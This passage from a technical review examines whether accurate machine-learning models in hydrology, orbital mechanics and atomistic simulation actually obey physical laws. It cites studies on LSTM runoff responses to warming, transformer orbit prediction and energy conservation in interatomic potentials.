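Warming could in principle increase yearly flow by moving runoff from summer to winter, which would leave less water present when evaporation is strongest. Wi and Steinschneider consider an increase unlikely because several studies of measured flows link higher temperatures to lower runoff in the United States.

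### How much water should a warmer catchment lose?

Checking only the sign of a response cannot reveal that it is far too large. Wi and Steinschneider therefore examined the size of the loss in their Great Lakes study, using 141 watersheds for training and 71 for testing, 212 in total.

The test relies on potential evaporation, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never ran dry. The Hamon formula estimates it from temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor formula is based on the energy available at the surface, most of which comes from sunlight. Their estimates agree closely for the past climate because sunny periods are usually warm, but they diverge when the air warms and sunlight stays the same. With 4 °C of warming, the gap averages about 16%. Earlier research found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the effect of warming, so the smaller increase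 from Priestley–Taylor is more realistic.

The researchers trained every model once with each formula, then simulated 4 °C of warming. With the temperature-based formula, the process-based models predicted median drops in average flow of 17% to 25% across watersheds, compared with only 6% to 9% with the energy-based one. The LSTM predicted similar drops with both formulas, and its median drop with the energy-based one was 20%. It had apparently learned to estimate water loss from temperature and ignore the potential evaporation it received.

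The national LSTM did no better, with a median loss of about 25% across its 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin. Its inputs do not include potential evaporation, but they do include sunlight, temperature and humidity, from which it could learn the effect.

Wi and Steinschneider traced the likely cause by comparing pairs of US catchments with almost equal precipitation. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow, close to the loss the national LSTM predicted. But the warmer catchment also received about 9% more sunlight, and its potential evaporation was about 20% higher. Warming a single catchment by 4 °C without extra sunlight raises potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. Because warmth and sunlight almost always occur together in the records, the network seems to have learned a real difference between places and applied it to a change over time.

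A rough calculation suggests that these losses are too large. In the invented catchment above, losing 20% of the flow, or 80 mm, would require 13% more evaporation, and losing 25% would require 17% more. Both exceed the 11.5% rise in potential evaporation, and actual evaporation usually rises by less than that because soils dry out. The check is not decisive for every river, because in a drier catchment with a runoff ratio of 0.3, a 25% loss would require only 11% more evaporation.

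Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge another weakness in the experiment. Warming the air while leaving the other weather unchanged creates combinations that were rare or absent in training, so distribution shift may explain the networks' failure. Yet warmer air with similar sunlight is close to what planners expect, and the researchers cite climate projections that support it. Unchanged humidity is less realistic and could account for part of the regional LSTM's error, but the national LSTM still lost 25% when the researchers adjusted humidity.

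None of this was visible in the accuracy scores. The LSTM's median Kling–Gupta efficiency, another score with a maximum of 1, was above 0.71 at the 71 test watersheds. The process-based models, using parameters borrowed from nearby watersheds, had medians of 0.54 to 0.58.

### Conserving water and limiting its loss

The study also tested a mass-conserving LSTM, which has the water balance built into its structure. Each day, the network divides new precipitation among its memory cells, moves water between cells in fractions that add up to 1, and releases part of it. Water released from most cells becomes river flow, while water released from one cell represents evaporation and other losses. The network therefore cannot create water, and all precipitation becomes river flow, stays in storage or is counted as a loss.

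However, it can send any amount to the loss cell. On some days, the loss was two to five times as large as an independent estimate of evaporation based on satellite data. Under warming, the choice of potential evaporation formula had little effect on this network too.

Wi and Steinschneider then added a limit. If the loss on a given day is L and potential evaporation is E_pot, the excess returns to the river:

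flow = water released from the other cells + max(0, L − E_pot).

If the network removes 5 mm of water on a day when at most 3 mm can evaporate, the extra 2 mm goes back to the river. With this change, the network lost much less water under the energy-based formula than under the temperature-based one, as the process-based models did. It also matched the evaporation estimate about as well as the best of those models. The ordinary LSTM still had a slightly higher NSE, but the limited network had the smallest bias in total flow.

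Part of this improvement follows directly from the design, because the flow formula now includes potential evaporation. The limit assumes that water leaves only by evaporation or down the river, so it would be wrong where people pump water out or where groundwater drains into a neighbouring catchment.

Li and colleagues found that a different mass-conserving network also conserved water but contradicted other physics. They tested five versions saved at different stages of training. All five conserved water to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed two to six other tests. In one version, a 60 mm storm produced 2.3 mm less runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one.

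### When the rainfall record is wrong

A strict water balance can also make predictions worse if the recorded precipitation is wrong. Suppose the records for the invented catchment show 1,100 mm a year instead of the true 1,000 mm. A model that conserves the recorded water and gets evaporation right will predict 500 mm of river flow, 25% too much. An ordinary LSTM can learn that this catchment yields 400 mm despite the wrong precipitation records. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that not having to balance the recorded water might explain why such networks outperform process-based models.

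*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 530 US catchments. It used two weather data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, which disagree about long-term precipitation, especially in the east, so at least one must be biased. The table gives the median NSE on ten years of held-out data.

| Weather data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
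|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, enforcing the water balance lowered the median by 0.01, while SAC-SMA's median was 0.12 below the LSTM's. With NLDAS, the two networks had the same median. Frame and colleagues conclude that a strict balance appears to reduce accuracy but explains only a small part of the gap between neural networks and process-based models.

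With Daymet, SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the eastern states, which suggests that Daymet overstates precipitation there. Yet both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, so they had evidently learned to correct for the bias. The mass-conserving network could do this by sending the surplus water to its loss cell. The loss cell also allowed physically implausible losses in the Great Lakes, but limiting losses to potential evaporation reduces how much bias the network can correct. It has no similar way to correct for records that show too little precipitation, because it cannot create water.

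This complicates any use of recorded data to test whether a model obeys physics. A network that has learned to correct for rainfall records that are too high will break the balance between recorded precipitation and flow, but it may describe the real river better than a model that keeps the balance.

### Warm days without rain

Yearly totals can also hide daily errors that cancel out. *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) examined the daily responses of an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well.

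They used impulse response functions, which describe how the flow changes in the days after a brief rise in a single input, here precipitation, temperature or potential evaporation. The effect can depend on the size of the rise and can vary over time, so the method allows a warm day in March to have a different effect from one in August.

In a rain-fed catchment, a warm day without rain should leave the flow unchanged or slightly lower, because some water evaporates and none arrives. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, however, a short rise in temperature was associated with more simulated flow, even without rain. The response to warmth also travelled through the catchment faster. In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM often treated potential evaporation as a driver of meltwater. Both increase in spring, but higher potential evaporation does not itself melt snow.

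The 70% is a share of catchments and doesn't measure how large the increases were. Some of the increases may be legitimate, since a catchment fed mostly by rain can still have some snow to melt, but occasional snow is unlikely to explain a pattern this widespread.

Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns that link inputs without a causal connection, missing inputs, and training on a mixture of snowy and rainy catchments. Warmth raises the flow in a snowy catchment, and a network trained on both kinds may apply the same response to catchments without snow.

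An earlier experiment supports this last explanation. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained an LSTM on 671 US catchments and picked 12 where the LSTM and two process-based models all fitted the records very well. They changed one input at a time and checked the response against what hydrologists expect. With 10% more precipitation, all the models responded in the expected direction. With 1 °C of warming, the LSTM often predicted higher flow in the four warm, low-lying catchments, particularly during floods, while the process-based models almost always predicted lower flow.

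Reichert and colleagues retrained the network on smaller and smaller sets of lower-lying catchments. When they used only the 211 with an average elevation below 300 m, its predicted flow mostly fell with warming, as expected. All versions fitted the records very well.

Training on more varied catchments therefore made this network worse in warm lowlands, whereas the national LSTM in the Californian study got the direction wrong less often than the regional one. The two findings are compatible, since Wi and Steinschneider looked at runoff over a whole decade, while Reichert and colleagues looked at day-to-day changes in a handful of catchments. A broad training set also contains more examples both of warm climates and of catchments where warm weather produces meltwater.

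### Choosing a standard to judge by

Most of these experiments evaluate the networks partly against process-based models, which have faults of their own. In the Great Lakes, switching the formula for potential evaporation nearly tripled the loss of flow that the process-based models predicted, a change much larger than the differences between the models. The models also differed on whether the lowest flows would rise or fall. The conclusion about the LSTM is more reliable than these disagreements suggest, because it does not depend on knowing the exact loss. The LSTM predicted similar losses for two very different amounts of potential evaporation, which no reasonable process-based model would do.

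Li and colleagues use 37 tests based on rules for mass, energy and momentum, instead of treating any single model as the truth. Each test feeds a model invented weather and checks whether its output obeys the rules. They first confirm that models with exact physics pass each test and models with deliberate faults fail it. The 22 process-based models they examined passed 76% of the tests that applied to them. One simulated 1.27 times the potential evaporation, and another held 363 mm of water in soil with room for 320 mm. The seven AI models passed 74%, but five of them are saved versions of one mass-conserving network, so the similar pass rates are weak evidence about LSTMs.

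The only ordinary LSTM in the comparison, a publicly released flood-forecasting network, passed five of its 11 tests. When the air became 3 °C warmer or cooler, its predicted flow changed in the right direction, but by too little in three of five trials. In the trial that the paper reports in detail, predicted flow fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of potential evaporation, short of the required minimum of 0.10. A simple model with exact water accounting gave 0.20. LSTMs have responded to warming in the wrong direction in California, too strongly in the Great Lakes and too weakly in this comparison, so a hydrologist cannot correct the fault with one general adjustment.

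The same network also failed a test in which Li and colleagues enlarged the biggest storm up to tenfold. In its predictions, only 7% of the added rain reached the river, compared with at least 56% in the exact model. LSTMs have done better on real floods, however. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) found that they predicted extreme floods more accurately than process-based models, even when trained without such floods. But those floods had actually occurred, whereas a storm ten times the largest in the record is far outside any network's training data.

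Li and colleagues accept that their tests cannot always distinguish bad physics from the effects of unfamiliar conditions. The catchment is invented, and they had to derive some of the LSTM's inputs, such as net radiation, from the generated weather. In an early trial of another model, a reasonable choice of value for a missing catchment attribute changed two test results.

Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes judging models against real rivers instead. The method extracts impulse response functions from measured rainfall and flow and from a model's output, then compares them. It applies equally to neural networks and process-based models, and it doesn't assume that any particular evaporation formula is right. It should work well for the response to rain, which varies greatly from storm to storm. The response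 to long-term warming is harder to extract, because past records contain the same close link between warmth and sunlight that caused the national LSTM's error.

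## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Biased rainfall records and disputed evaporation formulas made it hard to judge the river models. Simulated planets avoid both problems, because the researcher knows the exact law behind every data point. Astronomy also offers a famous case of good prediction without an underlying law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

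F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also explains tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned anything like it.

### A very accurate orbit model

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions once a week or once every six months. They left out the tiny pull between planets, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. Their network, a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers, receives the positions so far and predicts the next one. Each coordinate runs from −50 to 50 AU, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins, each 0.014 AU wide, and the network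 picks a bin much as a language model picks the next word.

On held-out solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. That figure alone proves little, because planets move only a short way between observations. Judging by the errors in the paper, repeating a planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998, measured against always predicting the average position of its orbit. But the network's mean squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

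### The inductive bias probe

A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have an inductive bias towards it. Given a few examples of a new task, it should extrapolate using the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. For one planet and its star, the physical state consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The inductive bias probe tests for this bias in four steps.

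1. The researchers invent 100 small tasks. In each task, the correct output is a random weighted sum of the six state numbers, and they supply it for 100 example sequences.
2. They retrain a separate copy of the orbit network on each task.
3. They run all 100 copies on the same new sequences. For each pair of sequences, they average the squared difference between the two predictions over all the copies.
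4. They repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the six state numbers directly, and compare the results.

Suppose two sequences end with the same planet at the same moment, but one lists its position every week and the other every six months. The state is identical, so the oracle predicts the same output for both, whatever the task. Suppose also that three retrained copies of the network predict 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 for one sequence, and 0.0, 1.0 and 2.5 for the other. The average squared difference is 4, so the network must be relying on something other than the state.

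The probe checks only which sequences the network treats as alike. It does not mark individual predictions as right or wrong, because a small set of examples usually allows several valid extrapolations. The orbit network did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks nearly always predicted a legal move, but after retraining they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Networks with better probe scores were also more accurate when trained on new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more pieces. The correlations between probe score and accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 across three tasks, though they cover only a handful of networks. The probe requires someone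 to specify the correct state in advance. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes it as a test bed for problems where the true answer is known.

### Asking for the force

The researchers also tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They retrained it on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest.

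They then retrained it to predict only the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. To find out what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches many possible formulas for one that fits a set of numbers. The search had access to the true masses and distances. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and call these samples galaxies.

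| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas resembles the law of gravity, and three do not contain the distance. If m₁ is the planet's mass in units of the sun's, the formula for sample 2 is nearly constant, because no simulated planet has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

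Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas do not show this, although they do show that the network did not learn Newton's law. According to the paper's appendix, the samples are different sets of points from one test, so a single retrained network could have produced all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may return a different bad fit for each sample.

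### Could the network have known the masses?

The strength of the force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own orbit. Gravity pulls a heavier planet more strongly, but the planet is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. The planet's mass mainly affects how far it moves its star. A planet as heavy as Jupiter, 10 AU from a star like the sun, moves the star by about 0.01 AU, less than the width of one bin. A typical planet in the simulation is about a hundred times lighter. The network therefore had almost no way to infer a planet's mass from the positions, although planet masses in the simulation vary by a factor of 10,000.

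The oracle did not have this problem because it received the masses. It contains no law of gravity, and instead finds the two training points with the most similar states and averages their forces. This method suits the test well because the researchers chose test points that were similar to training points. The oracle's success shows that the state contains enough information to predict the force, but not that the recorded positions do.

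Vafa and colleagues partly addressed the problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the retraining data. Within one orbit, only the distance changes, so a force of 4 units at 1 AU implies a force of 1 unit at 2 AU. The labelled points make the task solvable in principle, but the network would have to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 test orbits during retraining, then recognise each orbit and apply its constant. A network could fail at this even if it had learned the inverse-square rule.

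Two of their other experiments are more convincing. In one, on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The network then only had to predict a force that points towards the sun and falls with the square of the distance, which can be calculated from the positions alone. It still failed, but it had at most about 80 labelled forces to learn from.

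The other experiment used a new network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In these pairs, the lighter body moves visibly further than the heavier one, which reveals the ratio of their masses. The new network also did poorly on the probe, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. Some of the sequences still contain little information about the total mass. For example, two bodies with a combined mass of 0.01 suns, 20 AU apart, take about 900 years to complete an orbit, and a sequence sampled weekly covers only about ten years.

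Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a smaller version of the task. Vafa and colleagues gave them ten force values for each orbit in the prompt, so the models did not need to know the masses. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Two past positions or a hundred

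In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on three features of the training: the bins, the build-up of errors and the network's long memory.

The network begins training with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues tested how well Vafa's published network had learned this by using a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers to a known quantity. The probe recovered the bins' positions with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map of these positions cannot compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. In their tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins made the map's unexplained variation about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the training data cut it by more than half.

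This can't be the whole explanation. The same network predicts positions very accurately, so it must have some usable information about where the bins lie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A network that uses plain coordinates instead of bins doesn't need to learn a map, but its long forecasts are unstable because it feeds its own predictions back in, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, networks using plain coordinates predicted better than those using bins, whatever the amount of training data. A network with a long memory still did not encode the force precisely.

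Newton's laws can be used to predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. If it is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull brings it to (0.980, 0.199) instead. The difference of 0.04 is the acceleration times the square of the time step. A network given only the last two positions has to work out this correction, whereas a network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

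Liu and colleagues trained networks with different memory lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table gives the best R² from any layer.

| Past positions | Force | Ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

Choosing by prediction error would therefore select the network that encodes the ellipse over the one that encodes the force. The ellipse network is more accurate because its longer memory reduces the effect of noise. If every position has an independent error of size σ, extending a straight line through two of them gives an error of about 2.2σ, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. This is a real advantage because observed positions always contain errors.

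The probes show which quantity is easiest to read, but each network had enough information to work out both. The current position determines the force, and in these simulations two positions determine the whole ellipse.

Both statements hold because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In Vafa's data, the star's mass varies tenfold. A star twice as heavy would double the correction in the example to 0.08, but two past positions do not reveal the star's mass. The network would need at least a third position to measure the pull, so a memory of two positions would not readily fix Vafa's network.

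### An incomplete law is not a false one

A network that fits ellipses has learned something true, unlike a room model in which heating cools the room. The simulated planets do not attract each other, so their orbits are exactly Kepler's ellipses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's ellipse as a gain in understanding over a table of positions. Liu makes a similar argument in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, pointing out that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations. If the only task is to predict undisturbed orbits, the task does not determine whether a network should learn forces or ellipses. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing a simple curve fails.

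Other networks have also learned Kepler's laws. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network whose internal frequencies fall with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 implied by Kepler's law relating a planet's period to its distance. The match confirms a true regularity but does not show that the network computes a force.

The difference would matter if something, such as a collision, disturbed the planet. A network that calculates the pull from the last two positions would need only two new positions to predict the orbit correctly again. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions could mix the old orbit with the new one for many steps. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

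Learning Kepler's laws also cannot fully explain why Vafa's network failed. Liu writes that transformers like Vafa's learn these laws, but the evidence comes from different networks, trained on plain coordinates and a single star mass. An ellipse with the sun at its focus already gives the sun's direction and distance. A network that had learned such ellipses should have learned to predict the scaled forces in our solar system fairly easily, unless the retraining caused the failure.

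### Reading a network or retraining it

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the network had encoded the force and that retraining it on a small data set destroyed the encoding. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

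| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

The raw positions gave a much lower correlation than the network's internal numbers, so the network had partly calculated the force. After full retraining, speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the parts of the network that had changed most, but mass did not. For Jupiter, the retrained network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun pushed the planet away.

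However, the comparison may favour the linear probe, because the probe apparently learned from 10,000 examples with varied conditions, whereas the retraining data contained only one star mass. Better training data could explain some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05. The probe also did badly for Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and its estimate of the size of the force on Uranus was off by about 70%.

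Internò and colleagues also say they recovered the inverse-square law from the probe, but the evidence for this is weak. Symbolic regression produced seven candidate formulas, and they selected 0.1/r² plus a sine term. In the two simpler candidates printed in the paper, gravity grows stronger with distance, at least as far out as Uranus. One of them, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives 0.46 at a distance of 1 and 0.79 at a distance of 10. The correlation of 0.91 is better evidence than the formula that the network encodes information about the force.

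Linear probes and retraining tests can give different results without either being wrong. A linear probe shows that a quantity is easy to read from the network, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues chose retraining partly because many different quantities may be readable at once. Retraining tests whether the network uses a quantity when it learns a new task, but a bad result can come from the retraining method as well as from the network. A more direct test than either would be to alter the force encoded in the network and check whether the predicted position changes accordingly.

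Vafa's result is a warning to anyone who plans to adapt the network by ordinary retraining, whether or not Internò and colleagues are right. If they are right, the network had learned the physics but lost it during retraining, so a developer could instead keep the network fixed and train only a simple readout.

### Force direction and forecasts in new conditions

The direction of the force can be tested without knowing the masses, because gravity always pulls the planet toward the star. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained new orbit transformers of about the same size and retrained them on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored each predicted direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Over eight planets and two time intervals, the plain network averaged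 0.337, equivalent to an error of about 70°, and the best of nine variants averaged 0.544, equivalent to about 57°.

Even the best variant therefore gave a direction far from the correct one, which depends only on the current positions of the planet and the star. Unknown masses cannot explain this failure, but damage from retraining could. The networks were also trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million, so Vafa's original network might have done better.

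The variant with the best force directions predicts positions relative to the star. An extra training term also requires its internal description of a planet to change in a predictable way as the planet moves. Its mean squared error on ordinary test orbits was 0.140 AU², compared with 0.063 AU² for a variant that calculates how each pair of bodies moves relative to each other. An engineer who chose by ordinary test error would therefore have picked the pairwise variant, but the variant with the best force directions predicted more accurately on strongly elongated orbits and in a separate test with longer sequences.

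This agrees with the wind turbine experiment, in which physical compliance predicted errors in unfamiliar weather better than validation error did. The evidence here is weaker because the force scores come from one training run of each variant and the forecast errors come from three.

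## Forces between atoms: small errors and failed simulations

The force on a planet follows from a one-line formula, but the force on an atom depends on how all the nearby electrons arrange themselves. Chemists usually calculate it with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method. The computing time for DFT grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that estimates the DFT result from the types and positions of the atoms in a fraction of the time.

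### How a simulation uses the forces

The training data are atomic structures, each with a calculated energy and a calculated force on every atom. Training adjusts the model, usually a neural network, until it reproduces both. Researchers often give force errors in millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å). A millielectronvolt is a thousandth of an electronvolt (eV), a unit of energy, and an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre.

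In a molecular dynamics simulation, a program gets the force on each atom from the model, uses Newton's second law to update the velocities, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. One step usually covers about a femtosecond (fs), so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. After the first step, the model's input is a structure that its own earlier forces helped produce. Even a tiny force error can matter if it pushes the atoms the same way at every step.

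### Forces that derive from no energy

The true forces between atoms are the downhill slopes of a single energy function. If the atoms move and then return to their starting positions, these forces do no net work. Forces with this property are called conservative, and they keep the total of kinetic and potential energy constant in an isolated system.

A small invented example shows what happens otherwise. A particle of mass 1 moves in a plane under the force (−x, −y), which pulls it towards the centre and derives from the energy ½(x² + y²). Two models each get the force slightly wrong:

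- strong-pull model: (−1.01x, −1.01y)
- swirl model: (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

At a distance r from the centre, both models have a force error of exactly 0.01r, so their errors are equal on every test set. The strong-pull model's forces derive from the energy 0.505(x² + y²). A particle in this model circles about 0.5% too fast, but its total energy never changes.

The swirl model's extra force always points anticlockwise. On one anticlockwise lap at radius 1, it does work of 0.01 × 2π = 0.063. The particle's total energy is 1, so it gains about 6% per lap and doubles its energy after 11 laps. A clockwise particle loses energy at the same rate. If a motion mixes the two directions, the clockwise part shrinks while the anticlockwise part grows, and the particle ends up with more energy than it started with. In a simulation of many atoms, this energy gain would appear as heating.

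The fault can also be detected without a simulation. In a conservative field, moving along x changes the y-force by the same amount, with the same sign, as moving along y changes the x-force. In the swirl model, these changes are +0.01 and −0.01. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) turns this comparison into an asymmetry score, from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part. The swirl model scores 0.01. On a few water structures, four real models scored between 0.004 and 0.032.

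Those four are direct-force models, which predict forces separately from the energy. Other potentials predict an energy and differentiate it to get the forces. This guarantees that the forces derive from an energy, but each prediction typically takes two to three times as much computation.

### Low force error and early collapse

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warned early on, in *Forces are not Enough*, that a model's force error was a poor predictor of how well its simulations would run. They compared nine models on small molecules, water, a peptide and a battery material. For water, they ran five simulations of up to 500 picoseconds (ps) with each model and recorded when the liquid's structure became unrealistic. They also compared each model's diffusion rate (how fast the molecules spread) with the true value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. The table shows four of the models, trained on the medium-sized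 data set.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Average time before collapse (ps) | Error in diffusion rate (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | Too short to measure |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 (no collapse) | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 (no collapse) | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the smallest force error of the nine models, but its simulations soon collapsed. SphereNet had the largest force error and never collapsed, but the error in its diffusion rate was almost as large as the true value. Neither force error nor stability was therefore enough on its own to choose a good model. NequIP did well on force error, stability and diffusion rate, so an accurate model can also be stable.

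GemNet-T derives its forces from an energy, so non-conservative forces did not cause its collapse. Fu and colleagues found that a small local error could push a few atoms into an arrangement unlike the training data, where the model predicted enormous forces. Adding training data did not fix this problem for water. Such arrangements barely affect an error averaged over ordinary structures, and theorems on sampling error make this weakness precise.

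The study also included GemNet-dT, a variant of GemNet-T that predicts forces directly. On the peptide, GemNet-dT had a lower force error than GemNet-T (220 against 234 meV/Å), but none of its six simulations finished, while all six of GemNet-T's did. On aspirin and ethanol, however, GemNet-dT's simulations lasted longer. These models are now old, and we can't tell from this comparison how much conservative forces matter.

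### Heating in simulated water

Bigi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two versions of the same network design, PET, on liquid water. The conservative version computes forces by differentiating an energy, while the direct version outputs forces directly. The direct version's force error was 24.8 meV/Å, compared with 19.4 for the conservative one. The researchers then simulated water at 300 K without letting it exchange energy with its surroundings.

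In the conservative version, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. In the direct version, it rose by about 7 K per picosecond, fast enough for the water to pass its normal boiling point in roughly 10 ps. With ORB-v2, a general-purpose direct-force model, the water heated about ten times faster, though the model had not been trained specifically on this water data. Such a difference could not be predicted from a 28% higher force error.

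Most simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that can hide the fault because it adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. Bigi and colleagues tried two kinds, one of which acts on each atom separately. At its strongest setting, that thermostat kept the direct PET model within about 0.1 K of the target temperature but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five. A simulation then needs more steps to explore the same range of structures, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

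The other thermostat rescales all velocities together and disturbs the motion much less. The average temperature was again almost perfect, so a researcher who monitored only the average would have missed that the oxygen atoms were 10 K too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 K too cold. With ORB-v2, the oxygen atoms were 70 K too cold and the hydrogen atoms 36 K too hot.

Drift can also worsen as a simulation goes on. Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) built *MLIP Arena*, a benchmark that mostly tests physical behaviour instead of agreement with DFT values. They started constant-energy simulations from structures in each model's training set and measured how unfamiliar the later structures were. The direct-force models ORB and Equiformer violated energy conservation more on less familiar structures, and their simulations moved steadily towards them. Models that compute forces by differentiating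 an energy showed little sign of either problem.

### When test error tracks physical properties

Accurate potentials sometimes predict a material's properties badly, possibly because they fail to conserve energy. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, tested this with their own network, eSEN. They trained several versions, changing one design choice at a time, and ran each in 100 ps constant-energy simulations, 81 on inorganic materials and seven on organic molecules.

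On a data set of inorganic crystals, the direct-force version had a force error of 43.6 meV/Å, slightly lower than the standard version's 44.0. But the direct-force version's energy drifted substantially, while the standard version conserved energy.

Differentiating an energy did not guarantee success, however. To save time, some networks consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. A tiny movement can then replace one neighbour with another and make the predicted energy jump. The forces reflect the slope on either side of the jump but not the jump itself, so the total energy changes. The eSEN version with such a limit also failed the test, although its force error was almost unchanged at 44.1 meV/Å.

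The researchers then compared test error with errors in thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy. Both properties depend on how atoms vibrate, and therefore on the curvature of the energy surface. A model can get the energy nearly right at every test structure and still get the curvature wrong because its energy surface is rough. Among the eSEN versions that passed the energy conservation test, those with lower test error also tended to have lower errors in both properties. The relation was weaker when the failing versions were included. Fu and colleagues conclude that once a model has passed the conservation test, developers may be able to use test error as a substitute for the slower property calculations.

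This is the most useful defence of test error in the field, but the evidence for it comes mainly from variants of one network. The relation looks weaker among models from different teams. For example, DPA3 has a lower energy error than MACE-MP-0 on a common benchmark (0.039 against 0.057 eV per atom) but a larger conductivity error (0.96 against 0.65, where 0 is perfect). DPA3 may not be a real exception, because even a model that computes forces by differentiating an energy can fail the conservation test.

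The result also applies only to properties close to the training data. When Chiang and colleagues simulated the burning of hydrogen, in which many bonds break and form, the models' ability to reproduce the reaction was unrelated to their accuracy on crystals.

### Force errors in a conservative model

A model that conserves its own energy can still feed energy into the atoms, as measured by the true energy function. The rate is

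dE_true/dt = Σ vᵢ · (F_model,ᵢ − F_true,ᵢ),

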